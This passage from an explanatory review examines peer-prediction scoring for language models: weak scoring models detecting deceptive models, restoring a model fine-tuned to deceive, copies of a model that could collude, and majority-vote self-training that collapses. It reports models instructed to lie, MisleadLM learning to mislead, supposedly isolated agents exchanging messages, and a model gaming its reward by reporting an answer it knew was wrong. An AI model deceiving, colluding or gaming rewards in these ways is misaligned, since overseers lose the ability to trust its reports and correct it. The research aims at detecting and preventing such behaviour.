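The method works perfectly only if the designer's labels account for everything that the copied labels have in common. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally fails. Even when the copied labels and the designer's labels came from separate runs of the same model, the designer's labels did not account for all the correlation between the copied ones. They therefore cannot rule out that a worker gains by forming her own opinion and strategically combining it with the model's answer.

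A weaker condition is enough against workers who simply copy or guess on some items. Given the designer's labels, two people's answers must be more closely related than two models' answers or a person's and a model's. This held in the data when the designer used the same model as the cheating workers, but not always when he used a different one. If the designer doesn't know which model they use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and taking the lowest.

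The detection tests used real labels for 3,459 social-media comments and 10,461 comparisons of model answers, with some workers replaced by simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others guessed or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the comparisons, the new method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, against 70% for ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of the trials, the rate was 77% or lower for the new method and 43% or lower for correlated agreement. On the comments, the new method's rate was only one or two percentage points higher. Older methods often did better when few workers copied a model, because the copiers then stood out from the majority.

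Zhang and colleagues designed the method for labels and offer only a preliminary extension to written text, in which GPT-4 converts each review into 19 numbers. They also limit the method to tasks where human judgment is the standard. If models become much more accurate than people, any agreement that remains between people after accounting for the model's answer may come from shared mistakes, and the score would reward those mistakes.

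## Evaluating and training language models by peer scores

When the reporters are language models, a designer can compare them by their average peer scores. The designer can also replace payment with training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Qiu and colleagues do both, using Schoenebeck and Yu's source–target–expert mechanism.

### Scoring one model's answer by another's

Several participant models answer the same question and take turns as source and target. A separate scoring model serves as the expert, and the source's score is again the amount by which its answer raises the log-probability of the target's answer. In the running example, a scoring model that uses the common prior initially gives the target a 0.65 chance of reporting h. A source that saw l and reports l scores 0.283 if the target reports l and −0.193 if the target reports h, for an average of 0.028. If it reports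 h instead, it averages −0.041. The difference of 0.069 is the same as under the original mechanism's logarithmic payments.

Qiu and colleagues give the scoring model a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. They then calculate the log-probability of Bob's actual answer, as Lu and colleagues did with reviews. The answers include the participants' reasoning, so most of the score depends on the reasoning rather than the final answer.

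In slides about this work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea by asking how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4. Someone who knows why it is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 won't guess that others will say 4. This suggests rewarding people for predicting others while being hard to predict themselves. But someone could exploit that rule by answering at random and making honest predictions, so the mechanism has a separate scoring model make the predictions.

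### What the two theorems require

The first theorem assumes that all participants and scoring models share a prior over everyone's answers. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, as in the earlier mechanisms with logarithmic scores. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher score, although they score the same if they relabel their answers.

The theorem's statement extends this to the scoring models, which are scored logarithmically on their predictions, but its proof covers only the participants. A scoring model would score highest if all participants always gave the same answer, because that is easiest to predict. This is harmless as long as nobody trains the scoring model on its own score, but the slides list training all three roles together as future work.

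The second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as those of the participants and scoring models are independent draws from one population of priors. Let I₀ be the most that one answer can change the log-probability of another under any of these priors, and L₀ the most that two priors can differ in the log-probability they give an answer. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by deviating from honesty if there are at least

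16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

participants and equally many scoring models, where |A| is the number of possible answers. The designer must also average the scoring models' probabilities before taking logarithms.

These numbers can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers and every prior gives each of them a probability of at least 1%, even after updating on another participant's answer. I₀ and L₀ can then each be as high as ln 97, or about 4.6. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,500 participants and 7,500 scoring models. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives over seven million of each, even if I₀ and L₀ stay the same. (The proof refers to a version of the condition with ε² instead of ε, which would require even larger groups.) Smaller groups may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The training experiment used four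 participants and one scoring model.

Neither theorem explains why a weak scoring model should work. The first requires it to know how the participants' answers are related, and the second requires its prior to come from the same population as theirs. Suppose that 70% of participants answer 3 to the puzzle about the circles and 30% answer 4. A scoring model that cannot solve the puzzle considers both answers equally likely and expects any two participants to agree 80% of the time. A source that answers 3 then averages

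0.7 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.05,

while a source that correctly answers 4 averages −0.50. A scoring model that knew about the common mistake would still expect most targets to say 3 after seeing a 4, so the correct answer would cost the source much less. The case for weak scoring models therefore rests on the experiments.

### Restoring a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, scored the answers. Qiu and colleagues then trained the deceptive model on 120,000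 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring one. They trained on half the questions and tested on the other half.

Training on peer scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, a result the paper shows only in a graph. It worked better than training on a judge model's grades, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of the scoring model.

The task was easier than it sounds because only one of the four copies was deceptive. The three honest copies probably gave similar answers, so the deceptive copy's answer would often have scored lowest. Picking out the answer that differed most from the others might have produced much the same training pairs. Training on peer scores had little effect on a Llama model that had not been made deceptive. It restored truthfulness that the deceptive model had before it was made deceptive, but the experiment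 provides no evidence that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

### Peer scores compared with model judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive participants. In each experiment, the participants were copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and some had instructions to give false but convincing answers. Judges graded each answer from 1 to 10. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the grades predicted honesty worse than chance. Peer scores still predicted honesty when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the scoring model, and their predictions generally improved as the size gap grew.

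Qiu and colleagues explain this by how much the scoring model relies on the source. A capable model can often work out the target's answer from the question, so the source's answer adds little. A weak model has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer makes its prediction worse and gets a lower score.

A further test had only two participants, an honest copy and a deceptive copy of the same model. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, for some of the pairings tested.

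| Scoring model | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-3B participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants | SmolLM-360M participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 54.2% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 58.0% |
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 54.1% |

The two smaller scoring models mostly do better with larger participants, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5-3B does worse as participants get larger and falls below chance with the largest, and Qwen2.5-7B does well with participants of its own size. A designer would have to test several scoring models on questions with known answers before relying on one, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

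Recognizing correct answers was harder than recognizing deliberate lies. Qiu and colleagues measured how the scores of individual answers correlated with correctness, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scoring model or judge | Peer score | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
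| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best peer score does slightly worse than the best judge. With the largest scoring model, correct answers tend to score lower than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers would still have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness.

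Peer scores are more informative when averaged. When Mistral-7B scored Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to score higher. Across models and subject domains, average scores correlate with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation is about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer scores may therefore help rank models in technical subjects, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

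### When most participants deceive

If three of four participants are honest, a score for similarity to the majority would also identify the deceptive one. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues used honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma in equal numbers, so the honest participants came from different model families. Smaller scoring models again tended to do better. The same was true with MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 that had learned from training on human feedback to mislead people and needed no instruction to deceive.

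They then varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the scoring model, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With SmolLM-360M, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. A copy generally lowered its own score by switching from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same, however many of them were deceptive.

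These participants did not collude, since each was separately instructed to deceive and they had not agreed on a false answer. Participants that all gave the same false answer would be easier to predict from one another, so this test probably understates what a coordinated group could gain. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. In the slides, they suggest using a large and varied group to address both collusion and a reporter who withholds something nobody else knows, but they call this a heuristic and are not satisfied with it. The experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier, and all the deceptive ones except MisleadLM lied because they were told to.

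### Discriminators that learn from one another

Peer scores can also change a model's verdicts without retraining it. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method in which a generator answers multiple-choice questions and three discriminators say whether each answer is correct. The generator and one discriminator are both Qwen2.5-7B. The other two discriminators are DeepSeek models of similar size, one of which is based on a Qwen model.

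For each batch of eight questions, each discriminator earns Kong's determinant payment against each of the other two. Online mirror descent then adjusts each discriminator's probability of giving each verdict, without changing any model's parameters. It multiplies the current probability by e^(ηg), where η is the step size and g is the rate at which the expected payment rises with that probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After ten rounds, the majority verdict is final.

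Chen and colleagues prove that a discriminator's regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √(KDT), where K is the number of questions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best fixed strategy and the starting one. Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero. They also claim that the discriminators converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium. Both results assume that the discriminators start close to truthfulness and that payments are concave there. Other equilibria exist farther away. For example, if all discriminators always return "correct", every determinant is zero and none can gain by changing its own verdicts.

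The table compares the final majority vote with the best vote that the same three models reached by other methods, and with the most accurate single discriminator at the start.

| Test set | Best other vote | Best discriminator at the start | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

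ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA contains very difficult science questions. On GPQA, even the highest accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the other sets, the game improved on the best single discriminator by 1 to 8 percentage points. According to the paper's text, the weakest discriminator, OQwen-7B, became the most accurate, but the paper's table shows the reverse on these three sets, where OQwen-7B started as the most accurate and finished as the least.

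Honest reporting alone is unlikely to explain the gains. The score encourages a discriminator to report its own judgment, but it doesn't improve that judgment. Yet one DeepSeek model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%. It probably learned to match the others, because the algorithm adjusts each verdict separately over ten rounds on the same questions. Kong's proof doesn't cover this case. The gap between the most and least accurate of the three discriminators on ARC-Challenge shrank from 26 points to about 1. A plain vote on their initial verdicts was right only 71% of the time, so the game does improve on simple voting, perhaps by giving confident verdicts more influence.

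### Training on the group's final answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, have several models answer a mathematics question one after another. Each sees the earlier answers, and the last one's answer serves as the group's. For every other model, they calculate

r = ln Pr(final answer | question, own answer) − ln Pr(final answer | question),

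the pointwise mutual information between its answer and the final one. The model itself supplies both probabilities, so there is no separate scoring model. They then train the model on its own answer with the weight

α = 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)).

An answer with r = 0 has a weight of 0.5, one with r = 3 a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 a weight of 0.73. The model that answers last trains on its own answer at full weight. The order changes at random on each pass through the questions.

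Feng and colleagues say that models whose answers fit poorly with the final one should change more. The formula seems to work against this aim, because training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, and the effect is stronger for poorly fitting answers, which have larger weights. On average, this has the same effect as rewarding the model by α, the opposite of what a peer score does. The gains may instead come from the rounds in which a model answers last and trains on an answer that draws on the others.

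Their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the mean of the three models' accuracies reported in the paper. Each model learns from its own answers in ordinary self-training, and from an answer that agrees with the majority in the third column.

| Test set | Before training | Self-training | Training on majority answers | Peer-predictive self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
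| SimulEq | 15.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500-Numeric | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| MultiArith | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The method did better than the alternatives on all three sets, though not by much. Results from repeated runs of the same training had a standard deviation of about 1 to 3 points. Feng and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. They also didn't test the same procedure with equal weights for all answers, which would show whether mutual information contributes anything.

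Their theoretical analysis models how the strength of the group's answer and each model's ability grow. It assumes that the group's answer starts better than any individual model's and keeps improving as long as any model has some ability. The equations imply that every model eventually becomes perfect. In the experiments, the gains levelled off within five passes through the questions, and the best model scored 25.5% on SimulEq.

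A single model's answers can also be compared with one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues have a model label a set of examples, for instance as true or false. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict well from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues list the connection to this method as a topic for future work. Both methods favour answers that help predict other answers, but in Internal Coherence Maximization all the labels come from one model, so no second reporter contributes independent information. Labels based on some other feature that the model easily recognizes could be as predictable as labels based on the truth, much like marks from graders who all go by essay length.

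### Models that grade one another

Models can also simply grade one another. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 420 questions, answer all of them and grade the answers from 1 to 10. The ranking of the models leaves out the grades they gave themselves.

On two sets of questions with known answers, the average grade correlated strongly with accuracy across the 12 models, at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The models' grades for their own answers had a correlation of only 0.54 with accuracy on TruthfulQA. Peer grades were less reliable for individual answers to questions the models had written, with a correlation of 0.52 with one human reviewer's ratings of 540 answers.

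These averages look better than those of Qiu and colleagues, but the participants and questions differ. The graders also had no reason to be dishonest, since, as Margalit and colleagues point out, they were following a prompt and not trying to win. A grader that was trying to win could improve its rank by marking down its rivals, and it would get no credit for grading accurately. With 11 other models grading each answer, a model that lowers every grade it gives by one point reduces each rival's average by 0.09 and leaves its own unchanged. If developers begin to train models to do well in such rankings, Margalit and colleagues suggest adding peer prediction or dividing the models into groups so that none grades its direct competitors.

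## Whether AI models meet the assumptions

Critics of Crémer and McLean's auction objected that its stakes can be enormous and that real buyers dislike risk. Both objections are much weaker when the reporters are AI models in training. A training reward is only a number, so the designer can increase it without spending more money. Standard training methods also maximize the average reward, which is what a reporter indifferent to risk would do. The assumptions about how reporters' information and behaviour are related are harder to meet.

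### The case for AI reporters

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) makes the strongest case for AI reporters, and its argument relies on these free and unlimited rewards. In its model, an agent's type includes what it knows, what it can do and what it wants. Each agent reports its type, receives instructions from the designer and then acts. The report implies a forecast of the other agents' types, and the first part of the agent's reward is a quadratic score for that forecast, multiplied by a factor Λ. The second part cancels the agent's own preference among the actions that the designer wants. If the agent takes any other action, its reward is minus infinity.

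If there are finitely many types and each has a different belief about the other agents, a large enough Λ outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying, as with scaled scores in an auction. Honesty and obedience are then best replies if the others are honest and obedient, so the designer can implement any behaviour the agents are capable of. Bergemann and colleagues call this a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean.

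Their example has two agents and a state that is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, has type L. The designer wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. An H agent thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain the other is H. The table gives the scores before they are multiplied by Λ. The last two columns apply when the other agent is honest.

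| | Other reports H | Other reports L | Expected by type H | Expected by type L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report H | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| Report L | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Reporting honestly raises either type's expected score by 2/9. The designer orders action 1 only if both report H, so the action always matches the state.

But the example also has uninformative equilibria. Suppose one agent always reports H and the other always reports L. The first earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching, and the second earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching, so neither gains by changing. The designer always orders action 0 and is right half the time, no more often than he could be without any agents. Honest agents average 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3 each, so the agent who always reports L earns more in this equilibrium than under honest reporting, and the other earns less.

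In another equilibrium, each agent reports H with probability 5/6 whatever its type. Either report then earns 2/3, the same as the average score for honest reporting. Raising Λ multiplies all these scores by the same factor, so even unlimited rewards don't make honesty more attractive than the other equilibria. Bergemann and colleagues leave "robust full implementation", which would deal with unwanted equilibria, to future work.

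The result also requires different types to have different beliefs. Two models might know the same things and have the same beliefs about their peers but have different goals. A peer score cannot separate them, just as a seller's bets could not separate buyers who shared a belief but valued the good differently. This case may matter most to a designer who worries about hidden goals.

### Errors that models share

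Models can report honestly and still be wrong. Suppose two models answer a large set of yes-or-no questions, and each says yes half the time. They get the same 80% right and the same 20% wrong, so they agree on every question. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, they each score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if both were always right. A third model that answers everything correctly agrees with them on only 80% of the questions and scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it knows which mistakes the others make, it can raise its score to 0.5 by repeating them.

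*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

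We would expect models to share more errors than they would by chance, because some wrong options look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer. But the cause of shared errors makes no difference to a peer score. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

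Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 70% of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that κ rose with accuracy. The models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

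Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but a more recent test supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that no unsupervised rule can recover those answers, but a failed majority vote doesn't prove this. The surprisingly popular rule, for example, can correctly overturn a majority, but only if the models that know the answer can also predict the others' mistake.

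### Copies that change together

The definition of an equilibrium assumes that reporters change their strategies one at a time. Copies of a model don't fit this assumption well because they share weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so training that changes the weights changes every copy's strategy. This matters under the original mechanism because raters in the running example earn more than honest raters if they all switch to h together.

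Copies don't need to communicate to coordinate like this, because they may well arrive at the same plan if they have the same instructions and payment rule. In the example by Han and colleagues, groups of up to 27 out of 100 reporters could not gain by colluding, but 100 copies that reason alike amount to a group of 100. A designer also can't assume that attempts to isolate the copies will work. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged messages.

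Multi-task mechanisms such as correlated agreement protect better here, because copies that switch together cannot earn more on average than honest ones. But as with human graders, this guarantee doesn't cover signals that take little effort to get. Copies could all base their answers on some feature of the question's wording, and they would probably be better than strangers at picking the same feature.

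### What a training reward selects

Training makes answers more likely if they earned a high reward, so a model doesn't have to work out which strategy is a best reply. The resulting policy, the model's rule for turning questions into answers, did well against whatever produced the reward, but it may be quite different from the honest equilibrium.

The clearest evidence comes from training with a simpler reward than peer prediction. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without using correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. On two of three training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems as one trained on correct answers.

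On the third set, 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Longer training on one of the other sets caused a similar collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model that learned to report a wrong answer to a problem it could still solve. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to a question about a sugar solution, although its written reasoning had reached the correct 68.4 grams. All its attempts ended in 0, so each matched the majority and earned the full reward.

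*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. The timing of the collapse depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness than on engineering choices.

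Rewarding answers that match the majority rewards agreement, which also fails with human raters. A multi-task score would be zero for a model that gives the same answer to every task, so these experiments don't show that training on such a score would fail. But they show that training can arrive at an uninformative strategy without anyone planning it, even after the reward has improved accuracy for hundreds of steps.

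### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training on majority votes works as well as it does at first. A model learns from a batch of many questions at once, and every question changes the same weights. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own reward. One wrong vote therefore does little harm unless other wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. The sum of 100 equally large errors is only about 10 times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 times as large if they all point the same way.

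To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers. They chose which rewards to reverse either at random or by a rule that penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting change in the weights and the change that correct rewards would produce. A cosine of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Values above 1 are due to sampling error.

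| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With majority votes, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models tested. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

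Shared errors may therefore do less damage in training than in evaluation. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured whether models make the same mistake on the same question, which is enough to give a wrong answer a high score. In training, it also matters whether mistakes on different questions have something in common. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when one misconception affects many questions. Always giving the same answer is an extreme case of an error shared across questions.

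Wilson and colleagues' training runs were also short. They report 20 steps of 256 questions each, or 5,120 questions in total. Shafayat and colleagues normally used 16 questions per step, so their model had trained on roughly 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy peaked on DAPO. The models and questions differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before a collapse could begin. By then, training on correct answers already worked better than training on majority votes. On the MATH-500 test set, the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5% after training on correct answers, but only to 77.2% after training on majority votes.

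Their training method also shows that unlimited rewards may be less useful than in Bergemann and colleagues' model. The method subtracts the average reward for a question and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the peer score by Λ has no effect if that score is the whole reward. The designer can still give the score more weight relative to other parts of the reward, but it's unclear whether this would outweigh the AI model's existing goals, which Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge are opaque.

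### What counts as a model's signal

A diner's signal is her experience of a meal. It is less obvious what private information a model has, since models that answer the same question are all given the same text. Qiu and colleagues define a model's signal as its "personal answer", which only that model has access to. This is plausible for models with different training data, since each may have learned something that the others haven't, but copies of one model given the same prompt differ only in the random sampling of their outputs.

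Suppose each copy answers 3 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, and knows these probabilities. Whether a copy arrives at 3 or 4, it assigns probability 0.7 to another copy answering 3. Stochastic relevance fails, so no score based on the other copy's answer can give a copy a strict incentive to report honestly in both cases. If the score rewards agreement, the best report is always 3, which fits the finding that training on majority votes strengthens the most common answer. One copy's answer helps predict another's only for someone who doesn't know the probabilities, such as a scoring model or a copy that is unsure of its own tendencies.

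It is also unclear whether models have beliefs about their peers in the sense the theory requires. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a model's "preferences" may only be shorthand for coherent behaviour. One could treat beliefs the same way during training, because the rewards depend on how often peers actually give each answer, not on what the model expects. The model doesn't have to know the prior or understand why honesty is rewarded. But its policy then reflects the questions and peers used in training, and may not suit others.

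Expectations matter more if a model reasons about its score while it answers. Bergemann and colleagues' theory allows for beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and so on without end, but they say that current models may lack such sophisticated beliefs. The theory also requires the mechanism's designer to know which belief goes with each type. Qiu and colleagues' method relies on a scoring model's estimates instead.

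### Different models and trusted answers

A designer can make reporters more independent by using models from different companies with different architectures. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the HuggingFace data, two otherwise average models that differ in both respects give the same answer to about 40% of the questions both get wrong, compared with about 54% for models that share both. On Helm, sharing a company adds only about two percentage points. Using models with different origins helps, but most of the shared errors remain. The designer could instead choose models whose errors overlap little on questions with known answers.

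Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that such differences help in training. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy. These experiments used labels rather than peer scores.

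Several scoring models may also be better than one. Qiu and colleagues report that resistance to deception increased with the number of participants and scoring models. Averaging over several scoring models reduces errors that differ between them but not errors they share. Scoring models might also favour participants that resemble them, as judge models do. Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine judges they tested, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

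Rephrasing a question can add some variety to a single model's answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that rewarding agreement across rephrased questions kept training stable on three Qwen models, while ordinary majority voting led to a sharp decline. A model that always gave the same answer would still earn the full reward, so the method may delay a collapse without removing the incentive for it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that even with safeguards against wrong majorities, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

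A few trusted answers are at least enough to detect a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. When they stopped, accuracy on other test sets was close to its peak, because it peaked at nearly the same step on all of them. Stopping early preserves the model's gains but doesn't make further training useful.

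They also tried two remedies that need no correct answers. Training on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities delayed the collapse. Taking the majority answers from the original model, instead of the one in training, kept accuracy stable at a similar level. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, fixed answers like these were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the weights much less in the right direction, so the stability may come with slower learning.
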